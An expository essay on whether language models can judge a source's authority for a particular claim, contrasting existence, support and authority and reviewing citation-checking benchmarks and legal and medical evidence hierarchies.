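# Can language models judge whether a source has authority for a specific claim?

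## Existence, support and authority: three questions about a citation

A citation links a claim to a document, so that a reader can check the claim or at least see who supports it. Scholars, lawyers, doctors and journalists all cite sources, and each profession has rules about which documents can properly support which claims. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also write text with citations, often on questions of law, medicine and public policy. A reader who does not open the cited documents has to trust that they are the right ones.

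*Existence*, the simplest of the three questions, is whether anyone can find the document. Taranukhin and Shwartz give an example in *Position* (2026), a paper on the legal errors of language models. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed court decisions and quotations that ChatGPT had made up, and a New York federal court sanctioned them in 2023. *Support* is whether the document's contents back the claim. For example, a real study of a drug in adults does not back a statement about infants.

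A source has *authority for a claim* if it is the right kind of document, with the right rank, place and date, to settle the claim or properly back it. Suppose a writer accurately quotes a company's press release that clearly states what a new statute requires. The press release exists and supports the claim, but it is the wrong source to cite, because the company has no power to make law and anyone acting on the claim would need the statute. A single preprint (a paper posted before any journal has reviewed it) is similarly poor backing for the statement that a finding is settled.

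It can be hard to tell whether a citation fails on support or on authority. Taranukhin and Shwartz want evaluators to score legal answers by the relation between each claim and its authority. In their example, a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the time to appeal is 30 days. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) is a real rule on appeal deadlines and gives 30 days, but the provision next to it gives 60 days whenever the United States or a federal agency is a party. They count the 30-day rule as failing on support because it backs only a narrower claim about ordinary civil appeals. One could equally say that the rule has the right rank but does not apply to these facts. Either way, the citation would pass a check that required only a real document on the right topic.

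### One rule, five documents

Suppose a transport agency requires automatic brakes on new delivery vans for a three-year trial, then makes the rule permanent. Five documents discuss the rule: the agency's press release, the text of the regulation with its preamble, a news report, a preprint on accident numbers during the trial, and an evaluation of the trial whose result a second research team has reproduced with different data. Each document states all three claims in the table, so all fifteen pairings of document and claim pass on existence and support, and only authority varies.

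| Source | "The agency announced a rule" | "The rule requires automatic brakes" | "The rule reduced accidents" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | Best: it is the announcement | Weak: a summary without legal force | Weak: the agency is praising its own policy |
| Text of the regulation | Fair: proves adoption, not the announcement | Best: these are the words that bind | Weak: a preamble is not a study |
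| News report | Good: an outside account | Weak: a paraphrase | Weak: second-hand |
| Preprint | Weak: a passing mention | Weak: a passing mention | Fair: direct evidence, but one unreviewed study |
| Replicated evaluation | Weak: a passing mention | Weak: a passing mention | Best: direct evidence that has held up |

The best source changes with each column, so no single ranking of the five documents works for every claim. A small change in a claim's wording can also change the best source. If the third claim became "the agency credits the rule with reducing accidents", the press release would be the best source and the evaluation would be nearly irrelevant. Dates matter in the middle column because a later repeal would leave the regulation's text in place and unchanged but would change its *status*, meaning whether a source still stands.

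*General reputation*, meaning how well known or trusted a source is regardless of the claim, cannot replace this judgment. Even if the news report had run in the most respected newspaper in the country, it would not come first in any of the three columns. It might well come first for a different claim, such as that haulage firms had lobbied against the rule, because the agency has some reason to leave that out of its own documents.

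### Wilson's cognitive authority

Library science has called this kind of relation "cognitive authority" since 1983, when Patrick Wilson, a philosopher who had worked as a librarian, coined the term in *Second-Hand Knowledge*. People learn most of what they believe from others, and Wilson wanted to know how they decide whom to believe. Cognitive authority is influence on a person's thoughts that the person "would consciously recognize as proper" (quoted in Blechinger, *Cognitive Authority, Expertise, and the Conspiracist Mindset*, 2023).

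*Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information* (Rieh, 2009), an encyclopedia entry, describes cognitive authority as a relation between at least two people. Unlike expertise, it depends on someone else recognizing it. It comes in degrees and is limited to particular subjects, so a person who speaks with authority on one subject may have none on another. Wilson chose the word "cognitive" to distinguish it from administrative authority, the power to command, which a person does not gain by being, for example, the world's leading scholar of Hegel.

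Texts, like people, can have cognitive authority. A reader who knew the subject could test a text directly, but people mostly consult texts on subjects they do not know, so they rely on indirect tests. Rieh lists four from Wilson's book. Readers consider the author's standing and the publisher or other institution behind the work. They also consider the type of text, since people trust a standard dictionary without knowing who compiled it. Finally, they ask whether the contents seem plausible, a test that is always available and tends to favour what they already believed. Rieh also cautions that an author's present reputation does not establish the present authority of their old texts.

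Wilson's concept describes whom people follow and think it right to follow, and those people can be badly mistaken. Blechinger applies it to QAnon, the American conspiracy movement, whose followers treat an anonymous poster as an authority on any subject the poster raises. In Wilson's sense, the poster has a very high degree of cognitive authority, because followers even trust the poster on which subjects that authority covers. A source can be trusted in this way and still lack authority for a claim, as the table uses the term. Goldman (2001) draws a similar distinction in *Experts*, a paper to which much of the later philosophy on trusting experts responds. An expert has a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions, while a reputational expert is someone people widely believe to be an expert.

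The difference affects what a test of language models measures. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) cites Wilson but defines source authority as a property a publisher has before any particular document is considered, and estimates it from the links between websites. This is close to general reputation. Reputation and authority on a specific claim often agree. In the paper's opening example, the Mayo Clinic and lifestyle blogs disagree about whether drinking water with meals dilutes gastric juices enough to affect digestion, and the Mayo Clinic is both the famous source and one speaking within its sphere. But a reputation score doesn't show when a famous source is speaking outside its sphere.

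### Ranks in scholarship, law, medicine and science

Historians distinguish primary sources, which are first-hand records of something, from secondary sources, which describe or interpret it. The same source can be either, depending on the question. A newspaper editorial from 1933 is a secondary source on the causes of the Depression and a primary source on what editors thought about them. Advice to "go to the primary source" works well for finding out what somebody said or what a rule requires, but less well for finding out what research has established. A good review of forty studies is a secondary source, yet it is usually better backing for a claim about research findings than any one of the studies.

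Lawyers rank sources the most explicitly. In common-law countries, a court must follow binding authority, which consists of constitutions, statutes, valid regulations, and the decisions of higher courts in the same system. It may also consider persuasive authority, such as decisions from elsewhere, dissenting opinions, textbooks, and dicta, which are remarks in a judgment that the court did not need in order to decide the case. The same ruling can be binding in some courts and only persuasive in others, as when the federal appeals court that covers California issues a decision that federal trial judges there must follow but those in New York need not. A source can also lose its authority if a higher court overrules the decision or a legislature repeals the statute. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore remark that a blog post, a dissent, a district court case, an agency's FAQ page and a controlling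 statute do not warrant the same kind of claim.

Medicine ranks evidence by study design, usually in a pyramid. Expert opinion and reports of single cases sit near the base, followed by studies that observe groups of patients without assigning their treatment, then randomised controlled trials, and at the top systematic reviews, which collect and appraise all the studies on a question. Randomised trials rank above observational studies because randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average, so a difference in outcome is more likely to come from the treatment. This ranking, too, depends on the claim. The case for randomisation applies to whether a treatment works, but a large observational study may be the better source on how a disease usually runs its course, or on a side effect that strikes one patient in fifty thousand.

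Many panels that write clinical guidelines use a more flexible system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). For each outcome, the panel rates its certainty in the whole body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and observational evidence typically starts at low. The panel then lowers the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, evidence that addresses the question only indirectly, imprecise estimates, or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. It can also raise the rating, mainly for observational evidence, if the effect is very large, if it increases with dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than produced it. The same set of trials may therefore provide high certainty about blood pressure but low certainty about deaths.

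The other sciences have no such formal scale, but they have stages. A preprint has not been peer reviewed. In peer review, a journal asks other researchers in the field to criticise the paper, but they seldom rerun the work. A finding is replicated when somebody, ideally a different team with new data, repeats the work and gets much the same result. A journal retracts a paper because of error or misconduct. Retracted papers generally stay online with a notice attached, so a citation to one can pass on existence and support but fail on status. American courts rely on these stages when they decide whether to admit scientific testimony. Goldman explains that from 1923 to 1993 the test was whether the expert's method was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993 then recommended four criteria, including general acceptance and peer review with publication,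 but made none of them necessary or sufficient.

### The dispute over fixed ranks

*Med-R2* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds medical documents, ranks them partly by type, and gives the best of them to a language model. It assigns each document to one of nine levels of evidence and gives level *e* a score of 10 − *e*, so the top level scores 9 and the bottom level 1. It then multiplies this score by two other factors, which measure whether the type of document suits the question (a description of a procedure for a question about procedure, say) and how far the document helps a small model to produce the answer. For a document from the bottom level to match one from the top, the product of its other two factors must be nine times as large. When documents contain conflicting facts, the system drops those with the lower rating.

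Critics of fixed hierarchies object that none of these factors measures how well the investigators ran a particular study. A small trial that lost half its patients is still a randomised trial, and on a plain pyramid it outranks a careful observational study of a hundred thousand people. The proof that smoking causes lung cancer in humans came largely from observational research, since nobody could have randomised people to decades of smoking. GRADE allows for much of this objection by treating the ranks as starting points that the panel can move away from for stated reasons.

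Moving away from fixed ranks takes skill, though, and their defenders reply that the people who most need guidance lack it. Goldman describes the difficulty through a novice facing two experts who contradict each other. The novice cannot settle the matter with their own opinions about the subject. Many of the experts' statements are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true, and the novice is also poorly placed to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. That leaves evidence about the experts themselves, of which Goldman lists five kinds: how each expert's arguments stand up to the other's, how many other experts agree, how third parties rate the two experts (credentials belong here), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

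Most rules about sources are shortcuts for checking items on this list. Peer review and legal rank, for example, are ratings by third parties. The agency's press release is a weak source on accidents because the agency has an interest in the result. Similarly, a juror who didn't see the crime can compare two eyewitnesses by asking who was at the scene and whose eyesight is good.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones but doubts that novices can apply them well. Novices who judge experts by their arguments favor smooth speakers, so a well-prepared industry advocate will outshine a real climate scientist who debates poorly. Credentials and citation counts are also hard for novices to use. Dissenters reply that a clique controls the journals, and a novice cannot tell whether they are right without much of the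 expertise the criteria were supposed to make unnecessary. Levy argues that people use the criteria to extend their existing trust to new sources, so someone who starts by trusting the wrong people will extend that trust just as easily.

A reader who has found a good source must still decide how far to defer to it. Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* gives a strong answer, which Baril lays out in a review of the same title. On Zagzebski's view, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason for me to believe it that "replaces my other reasons" rather than adding to them. She calls this preemption. I still have my other reasons, but I no longer weigh them, much as a driver stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against being late.

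The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and rests on track records. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains it before arguing against it. In an invented example, a reader is right on 70% of some range of yes-or-no questions and an authority is right on 90%, with independent errors. They disagree on 34% of the questions, and on those the authority is right about four times in five. A reader who always defers scores 90%, while one who sticks to their own view in a random half of the disagreements scores 80%. On these assumptions, giving weight to one's own opinion only adds errors. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. Humans bet on green three times out of four, so they are right 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to when the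 light flashes.

Lackey has two objections to the view behind this. First, a person raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that following the group will lead to beliefs that survive reflection, because the group supplied the standards for reflecting. Second, a reader who has set aside all other evidence has no grounds for rejecting an outrageous statement, such as a trusted pastor's assertion that women are morally inferior to men. Lackey proposes that readers instead treat experts as advisors and weigh their word with everything else. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) also argues against preemption, which it calls a "Hobbesian approach". The dispute is still open, and *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) considers what duties toward experts might remain for those who reject preemption.

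Raz's argument assumes that the reader has no other relevant information. A fixed hierarchy applies the same reasoning to documents. It assumes that sources of a higher type are right more often, which is a sensible basis for choosing between them if the reader knows only their type. That basis becomes weaker once the reader learns something about the particular document, such as that the trial lost half its patients or that a court has since overruled the case. A test that scores language models against a fixed ranking would therefore penalize a model that had the full text and made the defensible choice of a strong observational study over a weak trial.

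Counting sources can overstate the support for a claim. Goldman imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that four people repeat after hearing it from the same place. The extra people seem to add no support. The equivalent in a cited answer is *false corroboration*, in which several citations presented as independent trace back to one original source. An answer that cites the transport agency's press release and three news reports written from it has only one source for its claim. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that the principle behind Goldman's examples holds in general. Levy points out that scientists properly rely on one another all the time, so it takes knowledge of the field to tell when they do so too much. The press release is an easier case because the news reports add no observations of their own.

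### How a model comes by a source

A person judging a source usually has the text, but a language model may not. A source can get into a model's answer in three main ways.

The oldest way for a model to produce a reference is from training memory. After training on an enormous quantity of text, it can write out titles, authors and case names without consulting a document. Nothing links the reference to a real page at that moment, which is how invented cases arise. Memory also cannot contain a retraction or repeal that came after the training data ended. Lu and colleagues give outdated training data as one reason for looking things up instead.

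*Retrieval-augmented generation* means fetching documents when a question is asked and placing them in the model's input. The model works from whatever the fetching software passes along, which may be less than a reader would expect. Lu and colleagues built a collection of about 1.09 million documents: 600,000 academic papers, 470,000 reference entries, 10,000 books and 10,000 clinical guidelines. They split the long ones into pieces of up to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), by chapter where they could. A piece from the middle of a book has no title page, so the model's input includes the author, publisher and year only if the builders attach them. In their experiments on web domains, Yao and colleagues deliberately varied how much information models received, giving them the domain name alone in one condition and the name with a snippet of the page in the other.

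A *search agent* is a model that runs its own searches, reads pages and writes an answer with citations. It typically gets a list of results with titles, addresses and sometimes dates, and then the text of the pages it opens. It can also search for a retraction notice or a newer version of a regulation, which a model working from memory or a fixed set of passages cannot do. If a source is behind a paywall, the agent may have only an abstract or someone else's summary.

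The name, date, text and web address that a model sees all bear on a source's authority, but each can mislead. A name brings a reputation with it. A date may show when somebody uploaded the page rather than when the rule took effect. Numbered sections or a methods paragraph often show what kind of document the text is, but an author can imitate that form. An address ending in .gov identifies the publisher as a government body, but a transport agency would keep its press release, FAQ page and regulation on the same website, and only the regulation settles what the rule requires.

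## What automated citation checks measure

Search agents produce more citations than people can check by hand, so researchers have automated the checking. Software extracts each claim and its citation, then downloads the cited page. An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, compares the claim with the page. Most of these checks test whether the source exists and supports the claim, but not whether it has authority for that claim.

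### Links, topics and facts

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model worked as a deep research agent, meaning a search agent that writes a long report with citations. A program split the reports into sentences and paired each sentence with its citation. Where a passage had one citation at the end, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. Every pair then got three pass-or-fail scores:

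- *Link Works*: the cited page opens.
- *Relevant Content*: an LLM judge, given up to 5,000 characters of the page, finds that it covers the same topic as the claim.
- *Fact Check*: an LLM judge finds the claim's facts, numbers and dates in the page. The pair fails if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves them uncertain.

Despite its name, Fact Check measures support. A false claim passes if the cited page makes the same mistake.

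Eleven of the models were commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Depending on the model, 94% to 100% of their links worked and 81% to 96% of the pages were on topic, but only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the pairs passed Fact Check. The other three, all open models, produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions. Some Fact Check failures may come from the pairing rule, since a citation may be there to support only part of the passage it is paired with.

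Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls (searches, for example) two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's Fact Check score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Link Works and Relevant Content stayed above 92% throughout, so an evaluator using only those two scores would have missed the decline. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, which is plausible, but a longer search may also lead a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

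A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how often a citation supports only part of a claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions for agents, has a middle grade for these cases. An LLM judge found that 41% of 3,342 real citations from DeepSeek-V4 supported the claim, 46% partly supported it and 13% were to the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 8%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support in the body of a paper.

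The reliability of such figures depends on the judges. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges on a long report about 25 topics, from Amtrak to black holes. They altered about 60% of the report's cited claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date, reversing cause and effect or linking to a page on another subject. One altered claim defined a Taylor series as a finite sum of terms but cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. A judge should mark that source as relevant to the claim but not as supporting it. The report yielded 624 pairs of claims and sources, each judged on both relevance and support, for a total of 1,248 decisions. A panel of six LLM judges proposed the correct answers, and a human reviewer checked them all and settled the 378 on which the panel disagreed.

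Leung and colleagues scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of accepted citations that were good with the share of good citations that the judge accepted. A perfect judge scores 1. On relevance, F1 ranged from 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.91 for the much cheaper GPT-5-mini. On support, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with margins of error too wide to rank the judges.

The judges caught most of the altered claims, from about 86% of the subtlest changes to nearly all of the plain negations. Their main fault was being too strict, as they rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. Low support scores in other studies may therefore be partly due to overly strict judging. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions by hand to guard against this. The evidence on strictness comes from a single, deliberately difficult report, and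 two of the eight judges were also on the panel that proposed the answers.

Neither of Leung and colleagues' two judge prompts mentions authority. For relevance, the judge checks whether the page discusses the claim's topic, offers supporting information and has a clear connection to the claim. For support, it checks whether the claim's facts appear in the page and match. It has no instruction to check who published the page, whether a rule is still in force or whether anyone has reviewed a finding. The 19 alterations don't test authority either, because none of them replaces a suitable source with an unsuitable one that makes the same statement. If an answer cited the transport agency's press release for what the brake rule requires, the link would work, the topic would match and the facts would agree, so even a judge that applied these prompts without error would pass the citation.

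### Scores for the source

Some evaluations add a score for the quality of the sources. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) first show that a support score can miss false claims. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, and gave each claim a citation that matched it. They then replaced more and more of the true claims with the false ones. The support score from an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, did not change. Their own factuality score, which uses new searches for evidence on both sides of each claim, fell as the errors increased.

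*DREAM* found a similar problem with dates. It compared three reports on each of 20 fast-changing questions, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States: one based on current information, one on searches that excluded anything after January 2025, and one on searches that excluded anything after January 2024. DeepResearch Bench's comprehensiveness score was 50.02 for the current reports and 50.04 for those with the 2025 cutoff. *DREAM*'s key information score, based on a checklist that an agent compiles from recent sources, fell from 79 for the current reports to 45 with the 2025 cutoff and 22 with the 2024 cutoff. *DREAM*'s score can detect an outdated answer, but it does not test whether a particular cited rule is still in force.

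*DREAM* also includes a score called Domain Authoritativeness. An LLM judge rates every website cited in a report from 1 to 10. Government agencies and leading academic institutions get 9 or 10, established news organisations 7 or 8, and social media and unverified blogs 3 or less. The report's score is the average rating divided by ten. The score doesn't depend on the claims being cited, so the transport agency's press release and its regulation, which are on the same website, would earn the same score for any claim. A writer could also raise the score by citing a few famous institutions for trivial points.

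*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates individual pages instead of whole websites. It covers 3,996 pages that 12 systems (eight language models, three AI search tools and Google) cited or returned for 100 questions. An LLM judge scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities: relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, ownership, author, domain authority and layout. GPT-5's pages had the highest average score for domain authority (4.74), and Gemini 3 Flash's had the lowest (3.96).

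The judge in *SourceBench* receives the user's question and the page but not the answer that cites it, so its rating cannot depend on which claim the page is supposed to support. Two graduate students graded only 45 pages, and Jin and colleagues used those same pages both to tune the judge and to measure its error. The judge's ratings differed from the students' by an average of 0.41 points on domain authority and 0.91 points on freshness, its worst result. Freshness is the closest of the eight qualities to status, but a statute can still be law after thirty years without amendment, and a page updated yesterday may describe a repealed one.

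Both scores measure a source's general reputation, though *SourceBench* also takes some account of what is on the page. They would help a reader spot a report that relies on content farms, but not the harder case of a reputable source cited for a claim it cannot settle.

### Claim-authority warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a score that does depend on the claim. They write W(*c*, *a*, *k*) for the relation between a claim *c*, an authority *a* and a legal context *k*, and call it *claim-authority warrant*. The context records the jurisdiction, the court or other forum, the date, the stage of the case, the type of user, the available sources and how the local legal system ranks them. A claim has warrant when the authority meets five conditions:

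1. It exists.
2. It supports the claim.
3. It applies in the context.
4. It is current on the relevant date.
5. It has the legal status that the answer gives it.

Ordinary citation checks cover only the first two conditions, but in law, a source's authority for a claim depends mostly on the other three. Evaluators apply the test only to *consequential* claims, those that could change what a user does, such as a deadline or a statement about who qualifies for a benefit.

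Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways in which a legal answer can fail. One answer may fail in several of them at once.

| Failure mode | Example | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A filing cites a case that a chatbot made up | Existence |
| Attribution | An answer cites a real bankruptcy rule for more than the rule states | Support |
| Authority status | An answer presents a dissent as controlling law | Authority: rank |
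| Jurisdiction | An answer relies on a California trial order in a British Columbia housing dispute | Authority: place |
| Temporality | An answer applies a test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court has overruled | Authority: date |
| Procedural posture | An answer ignores the stage a case has reached, and so gives the wrong burden of proof | Authority: fit with the case |
| False-premise compliance | A model explains why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the same-sex marriage decision, which she joined | The response |
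| Epistemic overreach | A model states a filing deadline without knowing where the user lives | The response |

The earlier appeal-deadline example shows how the relation works. Suppose the court entered judgment for the Department of Veterans Affairs on May 1, 2026, and a model tells the user they have 30 days to appeal, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A). The claim *c* is that this user must file within 30 days, the authority *a* is the cited rule, and the context *k* includes the fact that a federal agency is a party.

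A check that compared the sentence "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) gives 30 days" with the rule's text would find a match. But a federal agency is a party to this case, so the 60-day period in Rule 4(a)(1)(B) applies, and the cited rule doesn't support a 30-day deadline.

The mistake could lead the user to give up their appeal. Thirty days from May 1 is Sunday, May 31, which would move the deadline to Monday, June 1. The true deadline is June 30, but a user who read the answer on June 10 would think they were too late.

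If the opponent had been a private company, the same answer with the same citation would have been correct. Only *k* differs between the two cases, so no score based on the source alone, or on the source and the sentence together, can distinguish them.

A model could avoid every unwarranted claim by refusing to answer, so Taranukhin and Shwartz grade the response separately. They consider whether the model should answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn, correct a false premise or abstain. In the appeal example, a good response explains both periods, says the 60-day period applies because the department is a federal agency, and tells the user to confirm the parties and compute the date. A response that only says "Consult a lawyer" contains no false statement but leaves out the distinction the user needs.

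Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their labels in a small pilot with six prompts. For each prompt they wrote three answers by hand: one that applies a default rule, one that refuses and one that gives only what the law supports. The 18 answers contained 42 pairs of a claim and an authority. All 18 passed on existence and topic, because Taranukhin and Shwartz had made sure that no answer named a fake or irrelevant source. Of the six default answers, all but the one about a private company failed on warrant. All six refusals failed as responses.

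The pilot tests the labels, not any deployed model. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the answers to succeed or fail in particular ways, so the results don't show how often real systems make these mistakes. The pilot does show that an answer can pass on existence and topic but fail on warrant, and that people can record the difference. It leaves open whether separate annotators would agree on the labels. Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge that their case would be weaker if warrant scores seldom changed the verdict on real output, and they propose testing this with 20 to 50 prompts and several public systems. A fuller benchmark of 250 prompts would take an estimated 125 to 250 hours of expert time.

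*LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, applies a related label to the output of real systems. It checks whether a cited rule exists and whether it applies. In one report, a research agent built on the model Qwen argued that a person who gives away real estate in a divorce agreement cannot use the ordinary right to revoke a gift. It cited Article 186 of China's Contract Law, which sets out that right and a few exceptions, none of them for divorce. The benchmark classes this as a failure of applicability. It could equally be called a failure of support, since the article read alone favours the opposite conclusion. For a more recent gift, the citation would also fail on status, because China's Civil Code replaced the Contract Law in January 2021.

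### Cross-Source Evidence Grounding

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for grading how an answer uses all the documents behind it, whereas warrant concerns one claim and one authority at a time. A team mainly from Peking University and Tencent published the method in October 2026. An LLM judge receives the question, the retrieved documents and the answer with its citations. It works through six layers and stops at the first failure. The answer's label is the number of the layer it failed, or 7 if it passes every layer it reaches.

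1. *Citation presence.* The main claim must cite a retrieved document that exists and is on topic.
2. *Multiple sources.* At least two cited documents must support the claim.
3. *Source independence.* The judge traces each document to its evidence root, meaning the reporting, measurement or dataset from which its support comes. The citations must have at least two roots. Two reporters who did their own interviews count as two, even if they covered the same event.
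4. *Conflict.* The judge looks for real contradictions among the retrieved documents. The answer fails if it ignores one.
5. *Aggregation or attribution.* If the documents agree, the answer must keep their limits and not, for example, turn a finding about early-stage patients into one about all patients. An answer that does so gets a 7 and skips the last layer. If the documents conflict, the answer must say which source takes which position.
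6. *Adjudication.* An answer that has reported a conflict must now weigh the sources by authority, date and internal consistency. It can follow one source for a stated reason, or explain that the evidence is too weak to decide.

Zhao and colleagues applied this scheme to 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All 256 had passed an outcome check, which tests only whether the final answer is correct. The most common failure, found in 85 answers (33.2%), was false corroboration at the third layer, which means citing several pages from one origin. Another 23 answers had no valid citation, 4 relied on a single source and 32 missed a conflict. Only 85 answers passed every layer. The sample is mostly Chinese and comes from one service, so the rate of false corroboration may differ elsewhere, but the result is direct evidence that a correct answer can have much less support than its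 citations suggest.

*Super Research* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, includes a measure called Citation Health that flags reports relying too heavily on one source, but it doesn't count this measure in its main score. *EchoSpec* (2026) tests how repetition affects an agent's answer. It adds paraphrased copies of a false claim, or the same number of copies of the true claim, to the collection that the agent searches. It reports that search agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its output, follow the repeated claims.

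The six layers work best for factual claims that separate observers can confirm, and they work poorly for claims about law. An answer that cites only the regulation's text for what the brake rule requires has the best possible source but fails at the second layer. If it adds the press release, it fails at the third because both documents come from the agency. Two blog posts that report separate observations could earn a 7 if they agree, because authority affects the score only when sources conflict.

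### Judging authority and training on the score

Real answers seldom reach the layer that assesses authority, and in the Yuanbao sample only two failed there. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a test set of 1,160 cases from real questions and search results. They added documents where needed, such as a second independent source or a contradictory one, and rewrote the answers so that each should stop at a chosen layer. Three frontier models helped check the cases, and human experts decided which to keep.

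Existing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gave the correct label in 22% to 87% of cases. Zhao and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models as judges, first on a larger model's worked judgments and then by reinforcement learning. The share of correct labels rose from 38% to 84% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 42% to 83% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The F1 reported for the sixth layer alone averages the judge's performance on passes and failures. The larger judge scored 0.751 after the first stage of training and 0.890 after both. The smaller one scored 0.924 after both stages. These scores are high, but the task is easier than deciding which source has authority for a claim. The judge's instructions rank sources in a fixed order, from official regulatory documents through independent research institutions, credible media and corporate communications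 to personal blogs. Each document is also already labeled with an authority level. The judge is instructed to consider whether a source's terms match the claim and whether it confirms the claim directly. Still, a judge that followed the order closely would rank the transport agency's account of falling accidents above the replicated evaluation.

Zhao and colleagues then used the smaller judge to train another model, Qwen3-8B, to write better-grounded answers. The retrieved documents stayed fixed, and the judge's label was the only reward. On 512 questions, the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, according to a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of answers with a label of 5 or more rose from 19% to 40%.

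Much of the gain came from simply citing something, which cut the number of answers that failed at the first layer from 186 to 20. Failures for false corroboration rose from 123 to 172 because many more answers reached the third layer, but the failure rate among those answers fell from 43% to 35%. For some questions, all the support in the retrieved documents traced back to a single source, so no honest answer could have passed. Only 50 answers passed every layer, up from 25.

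The experiment does not show that the trained model's answers are more accurate. The score measures how well an answer fits the documents given to the model, and those documents can all be wrong, as with the false but well-cited claims that Ben Avraham and colleagues constructed. Zhao and colleagues did not reward truth and claim only that grounding improved. They recommend using their score alongside a check of the final answer. Gemini also graded with the same six layers as the training judge, so its grades could not have exposed a flaw in the layers. A model trained this way might learn to put official documents first even for claims they cannot settle, and the experiment did not test for that.

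## Experiments that ask models to rate sources

Evaluations such as *DREAM* and *SourceBench* use a language model to rate websites, so their scores are reliable only if the model's ratings are. To test such ratings, researchers ask a model how authoritative or credible a source is and compare its answer with an outside ranking. Some use a ranking based on popularity, such as the number of links to a website, and others use experts' ratings of news outlets.

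In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Bashlovkina and colleagues at Google asked PaLM 2 models whether claims that fact-checkers had examined were true. Agreement with the fact-checkers rose from about chance in small models to as much as 80% in large ones. But the study didn't ask about sources, so a model could agree because it knew the facts, without knowing anything about the publishers. Later studies name the source and ask about it directly.

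### Ranking websites by their links

*AuthorityBench*, by Yao and colleagues, contains 10,000 web domains, each with a PageRank score from 0 to 9. PageRank, the formula behind Google's original search engine, gives a page a high score if many other pages link to it, especially pages with high scores themselves. The benchmark also contains 22,000 entities: 10,000 basketball players, 10,000 films and 2,000 songs. Their scores, also from 0 to 9, depend on how many language editions of Wikipedia have an article about them.

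Yao and colleagues tested five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They gave each model lists of ten domains, one from each PageRank level, to put in order of authority. They asked in three ways:

- *One at a time.* The model scores each domain from 0 to 9, and software sorts the scores.
- *In pairs.* The model scores two domains side by side, or just picks one. Each domain appears in several pairs, and its average score decides its place.
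- *In a list.* The model scores or ranks all ten domains at once.

Spearman correlation measures how closely the result matches the PageRank order. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For ten items without ties, it equals 1 − Σ*d*²/165, where *d* is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings. The table gives the scores for the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, with and without a snippet of text from each website.

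| Method | Qwen3-8B, name only | Qwen3-8B, with text | Qwen3-32B, name only | Qwen3-32B, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pairs, scored | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| List, scored | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| List, ranked | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The best score, 0.75, means a typical domain was about two places from its PageRank position. When the models were given only names, the scoring method made a large difference for the smaller model and almost none for the larger one. Scoring in pairs takes 35 comparisons for each list of ten, while scoring the whole list takes one request, so Yao and colleagues consider the list method more efficient.

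These scores probably overstate how well the models would order a random set of websites. Most domains in the collection have low PageRank, but every test list includes some of the most heavily linked ones, which are easy to recognise. Qwen3-32B picked the domain with the higher PageRank 99% of the time when the two were at least five levels apart, but only 37% of the time when they were one or two levels apart. Guessing would give 50%, so either it tended to pick the domain with the lower PageRank or many of its answers were unusable.

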